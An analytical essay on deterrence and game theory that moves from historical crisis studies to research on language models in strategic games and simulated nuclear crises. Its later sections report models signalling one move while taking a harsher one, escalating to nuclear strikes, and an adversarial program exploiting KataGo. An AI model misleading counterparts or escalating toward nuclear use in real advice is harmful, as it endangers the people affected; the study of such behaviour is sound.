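Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compared many crises statistically, but disagreed with Lebow and Stein about which ones counted as successes. Fearon (2002) traced the dispute to a flaw in classical deterrence theory, which ignores that states choose which disputes to enter. A challenger that starts a crisis has already considered the defender's obvious interests, so if it starts one over something the defender clearly cares about, it is likely to be unusually determined.

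The next table illustrates this with 100 potential challengers on each of two issues. They differ in how likely a fight must be to deter them, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| | Defender obviously cares | Defender may not care |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fight, as challengers see it at first | 90% | 30% |
| Number who start a crisis | 10 | 70 |
| Chance of a fight after the defender makes an explicit threat | 95% | 80% |
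| Number who persist | 5 | 20 |
| Share of crises in which the threat fails | 50% | 29% |
| Challengers deterred at either stage | 95 | 80 |

Deterrence works better when the defender obviously cares, but a researcher who studied only crises would conclude that it works worse. Ordinary statistical methods can produce related errors even with a large sample. In *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence*, Signorino and Tarar (2006) criticise earlier tests for using models that leave out how each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

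### Can rational players be surprised?

Lebow and Stein treat misperception as evidence against the rational model. R. Harrison Wagner replied in 1992 that rational players who are uncertain about each other will sometimes be wrong, so a surprise does not prove irrationality. An analyst who puts the chance of war at 7.5% is right not to call up the reserves, given what the call-up costs, but in 7.5% of such cases an attack will come and surprise him. An attacker also has good reason to disguise his preparations as an exercise, as Egypt did.

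Wagner's point is sound and rules out a common argument from hindsight. It also makes the rational model harder to refute. If a government can be rational whether or not it foresees an attack, a single crisis cannot count against the model. A defender of it can always say that Israel made a reasonable estimate and was unlucky.

A series of forecasts is easier to test than a single one. If analysts accurately put the chance of war at 5% on each of 20 independent occasions, about one war should follow, and the chance of five or more is only about 0.3%. The theory is also falsifiable if it predicts a pattern across many crises, such as more surprise attacks where mobilisation is expensive. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, tested a model of crisis bargaining this way, using Huth and Russett's data.

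Analysts can sometimes be faulted for a surprise despite the uncertainty they faced, because records sometimes show how they reached their estimate. The Agranat Commission found that Israeli intelligence had received numerous warnings and had explained an unprecedented build-up as defensive in Syria and as an exercise in Egypt. It also found that the head of Military Intelligence held back from measures that might have produced important information. A low estimate of the probability of war may have been reasonable in September, but the estimate of "lower than low" in the final days is much harder to defend.

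### Gains, losses and the reference point

Whether a leader thinks of a territory as a prize or as something he has lost makes no difference to expected payoffs, which depend only on outcomes, but it does matter in prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, which is often what they have now but may be what they used to have or think they deserve. Losses matter more to them than gains of the same size (loss aversion). Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, so people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they hope to avoid a loss.

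In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the question described lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When it described deaths, 78% chose the gamble, although the outcomes were the same.

The challenger in the earlier example would gain 3 if the defender yielded and lose 4 in a fight. Judging by expected payoffs, he would challenge only if the chance of a fight was below 43%. Under prospect theory, using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a gain of *x* is worth *x*<sup>0.88</sup> and a loss of *x* is worth −2.25*x*<sup>0.88</sup>. The theory also adjusts probabilities, which this example leaves out.

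| How the challenger sees his current position | Chance of a fight needed to deter him |
|---|---|
| As normal, with a possible gain of 3 | 26% |
| As a loss of 3 that he could recover | 47% |

The same defence may therefore deter a challenger who wants new territory but fail against one trying to recover lost territory. Sadat's directive begins with the fact that Israel had occupied Arab land for more than six years. If the Israelis had also come to think of the Sinai as theirs, both sides would have been trying to avoid a loss and willing to take more risks.

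In *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, Berejikian (2002) brought these ideas into formal deterrence theory. He kept the usual incentives in three standard deterrence games but replaced rational choice with prospect theory. The resulting model has its own conditions for successful deterrence, and its explanations for failure contradict the conventional view.

The main difficulty in forecasting is identifying the reference point. Sadat might have compared his position with Egypt's borders before 1967, with the deadlock of 1973 or with what he hoped to win in negotiations. As with payoffs, the analyst has to identify the reference point before the event, using evidence such as a leader's private statements about what he has lost. Prospect theory may also be unnecessary to explain the 1973 war, because expected payoffs alone predict war in the example where deadlock has a low payoff.

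### When nobody is in charge of the whole decision

All these models still treat the adversary as one mind. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison compared that approach with two others by applying each to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In his organisational model, a government's actions are largely the output of departments following their routines. The secret Soviet deployment of missiles to Cuba is hard to explain as a single careful plan, because crews did little to camouflage the sites and an American spy plane photographed them. The lack of camouflage makes more sense if the crews built the sites as they did at home, where they had less need to hide them.

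Allison's other model treats a decision as the result of bargaining between officials who want different things. They may end up with an outcome that none of them would have chosen alone. Such a government may not even have consistent preferences. Suppose three equally powerful officials rank their options in a crisis as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
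| **Defence minister** | Air strike | Blockade | Do nothing |
| **Foreign minister** | Blockade | Do nothing | Air strike |
| **Finance minister** | Do nothing | Air strike | Blockade |

Two of the three officials prefer an air strike to a blockade, two prefer a blockade to doing nothing, and two prefer doing nothing to an air strike. Each official's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no set of payoffs can represent what the government wants. The government's choice may depend on which two options the officials discuss first.

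In 1973, Egypt was close to the single decision-maker that the rational actor model assumes. Sadat removed the commanders who opposed a limited war, and according to Mossad's source, he at first told nobody the date he had chosen. Allison's organisational model better describes how Israel handled the warnings. Only one Israeli body assessed intelligence, so ministers had no competing estimate. On 1 and 3 October, a lieutenant gave his superior documents on Egypt's preparations for war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that another officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. An opponent who assumed that "Israel" knew whatever any Israeli officer knew would have badly misjudged it.

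Allison's alternatives are easier to apply to the past than to the future. To forecast with them, an analyst has to know the routines of foreign departments and the balance of power between officials, and governments usually hide both. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond also complained in 1992 that Allison's models were too loosely specified to yield clear predictions. The rational actor model needs much less information, which is an advantage when little is available.

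### Experiments with officials and groups

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. In a 2014 study by Brad LeVeck, Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues, 102 policy and business leaders, who had an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, rejected low offers more often than students and the general public did. The more experienced leaders tended to demand more. These results count against the argument, sometimes made by defenders of the rational model, that experienced officials avoid the mistakes students make in experiments.

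Refusing bad offers may be a useful habit for someone who negotiates repeatedly and has a reputation to protect, so the leaders were not necessarily worse strategists. But their refusals are a problem for bargaining models that assume officials will accept any offer slightly better than no deal.

Other studies give little reason to expect officials to be free of bias. In experiments reported in 2018, Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues found that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more inclined than ordinary citizens to persist with a failing policy because of what they had already spent on it, and to prefer whichever option was described as the status quo. In a 2022 review of paired experiments on elites and the public, Joshua Kertzer concluded that the two groups generally respond in similar ways, and that researchers tend to exaggerate the difference.

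Governments usually make important decisions in groups, which might correct individual errors. In three large experiments, also published in 2022, Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues tested whether groups reduce three biases that can make conflict more likely: taking risks to avoid losses, seeing harmful acts as deliberate, and valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it. Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals. Groups in which a leader decided did not differ significantly from those whose members decided together, and diverse groups did no better. The result is good evidence that discussion alone does not remove these biases, although the participants were not cabinet ministers.

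Groups do have some advantages in games with a clear right answer. Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter found in 2005 that groups started the guessing game no better than individuals but learned faster in later rounds. Groups facing a rare crisis seldom get repeated rounds to learn from.

Jervis recommended appointing devil's advocates to look for evidence in favour of unpopular views, preferably people who actually hold those views. He also advised officials to write down in advance what evidence would show they were wrong. Israeli Military Intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after 1973 and still had one when Hamas attacked in October 2023.

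## Language models in games with a known solution

An AI system can calculate quickly and has no career to protect, so it might come closer than a human leader to the rational player that game theory assumes. Most tests of this idea use language models, which are trained on text and can choose an action when a prompt describes a game. Researchers often start with games that have a known solution, so they can measure how far each choice is from equilibrium.

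### Remembering an answer and working one out

Famous games are a poor test of strategic reasoning because a language model can give the right answer from memory. Models learn from textbooks and lecture notes that explain how to solve games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the guessing game. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites an experiment by Georgousis and colleagues that changed the payoffs of well-known games. The models kept playing the usual strategy when it was no longer the equilibrium.

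Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating new games. Each was a two-player zero-sum game with 2 to 20 actions per player, and most had random integers from −9 to 9 as payoffs. The model received only a grid of numbers and had to propose a mixed strategy for each player.

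To score a proposal, the researchers added up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, then divided the total by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs. This measure of exploitability is zero only in equilibrium. The model had four attempts at each game, and only its best score counted. A score below 0.10 was a success.

In the security game with one guard and two targets, for example, payoffs range from −2 to 6. Suppose a model proposes that both sides choose a target by tossing a coin. The attacker then averages 1 but could get 2 by always striking A, and the defender could cut the attacker's average to 0 by always guarding A. These gains add up to 2, which gives a score of 2/16, or 0.125, so the proposal fails. If the model instead puts the guard at A three quarters of the time and the attacker still tosses a coin, the score is 0.06. That counts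 as a success, although in equilibrium the guard is at A two thirds of the time.

The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and for two simple rules.

| | 2 actions each | 3 actions | 5 actions | 7 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Equal probabilities | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
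| Model after training on solved games | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Model after training on exploitability scores | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

As released, the model did much worse than a rule that never randomises. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered its success further, to 10% in the smallest games. Yet it solved textbook games with perfect accuracy. Nie and colleagues call this regime *semantic lookup*, because the model links a game's name to a remembered action.

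The model trained only on games with two or three actions per player, but it improved on larger ones too. Shuffling the rows and columns or rescaling the payoffs hardly affected its scores, which suggests that it had learned something like a method for approximating the solution. The method was not very reliable, though, since success with five actions per player fell from 61% to 33% when only the first attempt counted.

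With about 12 actions per player, even the trained models almost always failed. Nie and colleagues call this *output-interface failure* because some models could not write out a valid list of 12 probabilities. Invalid lists explain only part of the failure, since after training that included written working, models produced valid lists 93% of the time but still solved only 4% of the games. The size of the grid doesn't fully explain it either, because models trained on solved games found the answer 95% of the time when the researchers hid a three-action game among useless extra actions.

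These figures come from a small model that had to answer in a fixed format, so they are a poor guide to the leading models, which can write and run a program that solves such games by linear programming. They are more useful for designing tests, because they show that a perfect score on the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence that a model can analyse an unfamiliar conflict.

Nie and colleagues also proved that if no payoff in a zero-sum game is wrong by more than *d*, the two players' total gain from switching strategies is wrong by at most 2*d*. But near a tie, a tiny change in payoffs can greatly change the equilibrium that a solver reports. A planner who is unsure of the payoffs can therefore put more trust in an estimate of how exploitable a plan is than in the exact probabilities of a computed equilibrium.

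### How many steps ahead models think

Most people in guessing games reason one or two steps ahead. To find out how many steps ahead language models can reason, Zhang and Sarkar needed games in which every level of reasoning leads to a different action. Many games don't meet this requirement. For example, if two players are claiming shares of a pile, a level-1 player claims whatever level 0 would leave, and a level-2 player claims whatever level 1 would leave, which is the same share level 0 claimed.

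In one game, five players form a ring and each names a number from 1 to 20. Each player scores the number they name, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. If level-0 players name 20 and players at each higher level choose the best reply to the level below, players at levels 1 to 9 name 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that kept subtracting 3 would name 8 instead of 18 at level 4.

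Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In some trials the prompt described the opponent's level. In others the model had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves, which contained some random error. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right action.

| Game | Told the level: Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level: other three models | Inferring the level: all four |
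|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 game with new numbers | 49% | 88.5–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54% | 87.5–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49% | 83.5–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring game | 41.1% | 71.1–86.7% | 55–65.6% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, they could reason far more deeply than people usually do. Sonnet 4.6 scored lower mainly because it stopped one step short at the higher levels, though it calculated each best response correctly.

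Inferring the opponent's level of reasoning was much harder in three of the four games. The models did better when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected of them. Sonnet 4.6 reasoned this way in only 6% of trials, and its accuracy was 40% in those trials and 19% in the rest. This comparison does not show that such reasoning caused the improvement, since it may have been more common in easier trials. The results with an unknown level are more relevant to real conflicts, where nobody announces the enemy's level of reasoning.

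A player who infers the opponent's level should also revise that estimate as the game goes on. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found no sign of this in the Qwen 2.5 family. The study used six model sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 360 combinations of size and other settings. In the main game, four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token a player put into a common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens but the group gained.

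People typically start by contributing about half their tokens. In the human data that Teo used, contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as theory suggests, but usually kept contributing in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning for the type of game and keeps to it throughout the game.

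A steady contribution may instead reflect a learned preference for cooperation and have little to do with depth of reasoning, because models trained to follow instructions started with higher contributions than models without that training. The finding may also not extend to stronger models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did defect in the last round.

### From what a model sees to what it does

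A player can also have the right information and fail to use it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looks for such failures inside three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated games with two actions, a simplified form of poker, and a word game with a hidden impostor. The researchers trained *probes*, simple statistical models that estimate a hidden fact about the game, such as an opponent's card, from the language model's internal activity just before it acts. They treated the probe's estimate as the language model's internal belief.

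These internal beliefs were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs in four of five tests, so a model's stated beliefs may understate what it has inferred. The internal beliefs were also fragile. Probes on the larger models could tell which of two types an opponent was more than 75% of the time when the types had different habits, but accuracy fell below 65% when each type's habits also varied between two kinds of round. Early in the repeated games, the beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. By round 10, the correlation with correct updating had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were reacting too little to new evidence.

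The models also often failed to choose the best action given their internal beliefs. In the repeated games, a best response to those beliefs would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. Llama 3.1 achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. The models fell short partly because they favoured certain action labels regardless of payoff. A quantal response model would not capture this error, because in that model the likelihood of a mistake depends on the payoff lost.

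In these games, the belief was about how often the opponent chose each action. A predictor using only the information in the prompt estimated this almost as well as the probe did, which makes the 95% figure less surprising. The models would have done better by counting the opponent's moves and responding to the count. The prompt also asked for a single letter, so the models had no room to write out their working.

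Written reasoning seems to help, but models do not always act on it. When Zhang and Sarkar told models the opponent's level, their actions almost always matched their reasoning. When the models had to infer the level, they identified that of the most sophisticated opponent almost exactly, but still played the level-0 action in 64 of 80 trials.

### The case for eventual equilibrium

Kang (2026) argues in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that such agents can still approach equilibrium if they play each other for long enough. The argument extends a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Each agent starts with a list of strategies the opponent might be using and revises the probability of each one after every round. It then picks one strategy at random according to those probabilities and plays a best response to it.

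Kang puts an upper bound on how much an agent loses by picking a single possibility instead of responding to all of them at once. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the probability that two independent picks would differ. For an agent that gives 90% to one strategy and 10% to another, that probability is 18%. The loss shrinks towards zero as evidence makes the agent surer of the truth. Eventually all the agents respond almost optimally to accurate forecasts, so their behaviour is close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

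The proof assumes that the game repeats forever, that everyone sees every action, and that each agent starts by giving the opponent's true strategy a nonzero probability. Agents must also update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the main version they know the payoffs, but Kang extends the result to agents who learn their own payoffs from experience.

A crisis meets few of these conditions. It may give each side only a few moves, while the theorem describes what happens eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. Governments hide their actions, as Egypt did in 1973, and overlook possibilities, as did the defender who dismissed the mountain track. The models that Sobotka and colleagues studied were drifting away from Bayes' rule within ten rounds, although they had less opportunity to reason than Kang's agents.

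The proof also excludes some games in which players need to be unpredictable, such as rock-paper-scissors and the two-target security game, where either side does badly if the other can predict its action. It does cover Chicken, because a driver does well if the other expects him to drive on. But the theorem does not establish which of Chicken's equilibria the agents will approach.

In Kang's experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each of five games for at least 200 rounds. With its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model always ended up at some equilibrium action in four of the games and never did in the fifth. When asked to predict the opponent's move before choosing, it succeeded in all five. However, the experiments counted both mutual defection and lasting cooperation as success in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

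Kang then told the agents to expect a particular pattern of cooperation. Neither version of the model ever settled into it, while agents using the full procedure followed it at least 99.5% of the time. Those agents chose the opponent's strategy from a prepared list and tested their replies in simulated play. This is good evidence that the procedure works when the right strategy is on the list, but much weaker evidence that models reason this way on their own.

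### Compared with people

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of fifteen studies, models were often more cooperative or fairer than people. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. Models did worse than people in a game where two players prefer different meeting places but would both rather meet than not. In guessing games, models came closer to equilibrium than people did. One group of models guessed around 18, while people guessed about 37.

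The comparisons with humans are rough, because many of the human figures come from older experiments and two of the fifteen studies had no human data. Cooperation rates also vary widely between language models. In Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, the highest rate was 48 times the lowest.

Teo suggests that people depart from equilibrium because their ability to compute is limited, whereas models retrieve the textbook solution. This fits the guessing game but not the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the textbook solution, defection, is at least as famous. A model that cooperates there is further from the textbook than most people, at least if the table shows its actual payoffs. If training has given the model a preference for fairness, the table is wrong, just as an analyst's table may be wrong about a foreign leader's payoffs.

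People may also change their behaviour when the opponent is a machine. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the guessing game for a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share of students who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

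Of the eleven students who guessed 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. Both models actually guessed 50, but the students still won because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50.

Practice may explain some of the change, since the students always faced people first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session that opened with the human version of this game, the difference in average guesses shrank to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The share of zero guesses still rose, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but the increase was only marginally significant. Even so, a forecast based on how people treat one another may be wrong when one side is a machine.

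### Great skill and high exploitability

An AI system can beat nearly everyone and still be far from equilibrium. Go is a clear example. Programs have been stronger than any human for years and, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), have improved the way people play. Go is zero-sum and both players see the whole board, so a perfect player who took each colour equally often would at least break even against anyone.

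In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect in time. The attack won more than 97% of games, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateur players could easily beat the attacking program. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

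KataGo's developer then trained the program on examples of such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers adapted their attack and won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. After further defensive training, another adapted attack, based on a larger and more oblong ring, won 56% against the May 2024 version. Training clearly helped, since 56% is much less than 97%, but it did not remove the weakness, and a better attack might win more than 56%.

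This problem was hard to see in KataGo's record against ordinary opponents, because they did not search for its weaknesses. The attackers could practise against a copy of the program for as long as they liked. An adversary could do the same with any language model that its developer has released for download.

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, approached equilibrium by playing against itself, using a method related to no-regret learning. They also calculated exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from Cepheus, which was less than a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand on average.

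Programs that aimed for equilibrium could still be exploited. In no-limit poker, where players can bet any amount they have, earlier programs computed an equilibrium for a simplified game and used it in the real one. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Bowling showed that several leading programs could lose more to a fairly simple method of exploiting them than they would have lost by folding every hand. These programs had done well against one another, so nobody could have discovered the weakness from those results alone.

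## Language models as leaders in simulated crises

A nuclear crisis has no agreed payoffs, so researchers who put language models in charge of imaginary governments usually have no equilibrium to score them against, but they can still observe what the models do. The first well-known studies, in 2024, found a tendency to escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulated wargames. All five escalated in some form, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, thought such tests were too short or too simple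 to capture reputation and learning, so he designed a longer one.

### Payne's simulation

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

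On every turn, a model assessed the situation and then forecast its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and privately chose what it would actually do (the action). Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's current signal or action before choosing. They could see the last five turns, and major deceptions stayed in the record longer.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne scored each action but did not show the models the scores. Surrender scored −95, a full conventional war 100, a first tactical nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and an all-out nuclear attack 1,000. The side whose action scored higher gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points of territory won the game outright. Each nuclear-level action (125 or above) carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that pushed it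 one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was unintended.

Three of the seven scenarios had no deadline except a 40-turn maximum, while the other four ended after 12 to 20 turns. The win columns in the table leave out games between copies of the same model.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Times it reached 450 or above | All-out nuclear attacks |
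|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 1 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model chose was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

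Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back off. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that left time for a response, and opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. At the tactical threshold and above, they did so after 18%, though an appendix to the paper gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. The two figures may differ by a single case, since 5 out of 28 would be 18%. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a blog post about the study, gives the 25% figure for tactical strikes, which seems to be a mistake.

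These rates are weak evidence about whether threats deter. Payne gives no comparable rate for conventional actions, so it is hard to tell whether 25% is high or low. The games also start with a crisis already under way and one side cast as the aggressor. Like the historical studies that looked only at crises, they leave out every challenger that a threat would have deterred from starting one.

The models used signals strategically. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when they scored below 200. Between 200 and 500, Claude went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its rivals did not adjust even though they could see the record. GPT-5.2 issued 241 explicit conditional threats, about seven times as many as Claude, but often did not act on them. Across all three models, opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of such threats. In deterrence theory's terms,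 GPT-5.2's most credible commitment was to restraint, which its rivals exploited.

### What the deadlines did

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. It reached the tactical threshold in all eight games with a deadline and in one of its six appearances without a deadline, counting the game it played against itself as two appearances.

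GPT-5.2's rivals predicted that its earlier restraint would continue. In one game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12 and judged that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities, and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini predicted another conventional move on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack.

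Reasoning backwards from the deadline might have warned the models that their rival's restraint could end. Restraint can be worthwhile early on because it may affect how the rival behaves later, but that reason disappears as the last turn approaches. Eighteen turns of restraint are therefore weaker evidence of restraint on turn 19 than they seem. The models were fairly good at forecasting ordinary turns (Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on the scale), and they made their worst mistakes when the rival's incentives had changed.

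Payne draws large conclusions from few games. If deadlines made no difference, a gap in wins as wide as 0 of 4 against 6 of 8 would still arise by chance about 6% of the time. There is stronger evidence for the change in behaviour, since a split as uneven as 1 of 6 against 8 of 8 would arise about 0.3% of the time. Both calculations assume that the results are independent, which is not quite true.

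A larger problem is that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, as Payne acknowledges. In one scenario, the models read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In another, they read that defeat means the destruction of the regime and that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading this may be responding to the scenario rather than the deadline. The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from a scenario about mineral rights, whose text does not mention nuclear weapons. There GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn, wrote that it had no later turns to recover in, and won with a tactical strike. But that scenario also gave the whole prize to whoever was ahead at the end, so it changed the stakes as well as the time available.

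### How often the models used nuclear weapons

The study's 95% figure describes two separate results. Both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and at least one side reached the tactical threshold in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives both figures, and HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* gives the second as 20 matches out of 21. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. The rates for individual models are lower, at 64% to 86%, because a game counts towards the 95% if either side crosses the threshold.

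The second figure may overstate how often a model fired a weapon. It covers every action with a score of 450 or more, and two of those, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat and neither side had used a tactical weapon. In the simulation, these threats had little effect on territory until one side had used a tactical weapon.

Only three all-out attacks occurred, and accidents caused two of them. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and tactical strikes in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes Payne's charts for counting both attacks as GPT-5.2's actions. This criticism of the charts is fair, although Payne's text explains the accidents several times. Someone who takes ten nuclear-level actions, each with a 10% risk of an accident, has a 65% chance of at least one, which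 is close to the danger that Schelling thought made limited wars frightening. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, and the rivals tended to read accidents as deliberate, a mistake that Jervis warned about in governments.

### Was the escalation a mistake?

Payne did not compute an equilibrium, and there was no complete set of payoffs to compute one from, so these results don't show how far the models were from equilibrium. Payne assumes that a leader wants security for the state, perhaps with territory or power as a stand-in, but notes that the code does not make this explicit.

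A much simpler game shows why this matters. Suppose two leaders each choose whether to launch a tactical strike or hold back. If only one strikes, that leader gains 2 in territory and the other loses 2. If both strike, the border doesn't move. Any strike also does nuclear damage to both sides. The table gives one leader's payoff for two levels of damage.

| | Damage of 1, rival holds back | Damage of 1, rival strikes | Damage of 3, rival holds back | Damage of 3, rival strikes |
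|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5 |
| **Strike** | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

If the damage is 1, a nuclear strike is better whatever the rival does, and the only equilibrium is for both to strike. If the damage is 3, both striking and both holding back are equilibria, but a leader should hold back only if the chance that the rival will strike is below one in three. A model that gives most weight to territory, or that assigns a high probability to a strike by its rival, would be playing a best response when it strikes.

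Payne's rules for territory also favor escalation, since the higher action gains ground and a concession loses it. The refusal to concede, which Payne finds "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", is roughly what one would expect from a player who treats the territorial score as its payoff. The same refusal would be alarming in a real adviser, because real governments care about much more than territory.

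The same game suggests a simple explanation for GPT-5.2's change under deadlines. A winner-takes-all deadline might raise the territorial stake from 2 to 4 while leaving the damage at 3. Striking alone would then be worth 1 instead of −1, and striking would be better whatever the rival did. A leader with the same dislike of nuclear damage in both cases would hold back at the lower stake, if it trusted its rival, but strike at the higher one.

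Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. He thinks this training created a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition. The guess is reasonable, but he cannot check it without access to OpenAI's training. If he is right, the model's preferences need not have changed when the deadline appeared. An evaluator who had seen only the open-ended games would have learned that GPT-5.2 was restrained at those stakes, but not how high the stakes had to be before it stopped being restrained.

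### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) covers far more questions in much less depth. It has 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about acquiring, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. Variations that change the country the model advises or add sentences that raise the pressure bring the total to 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the answer options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

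In the escalation scenarios, the model recommends not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

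The models often gave different answers when given the same prompt again. All five runs of a model gave the same answer to only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

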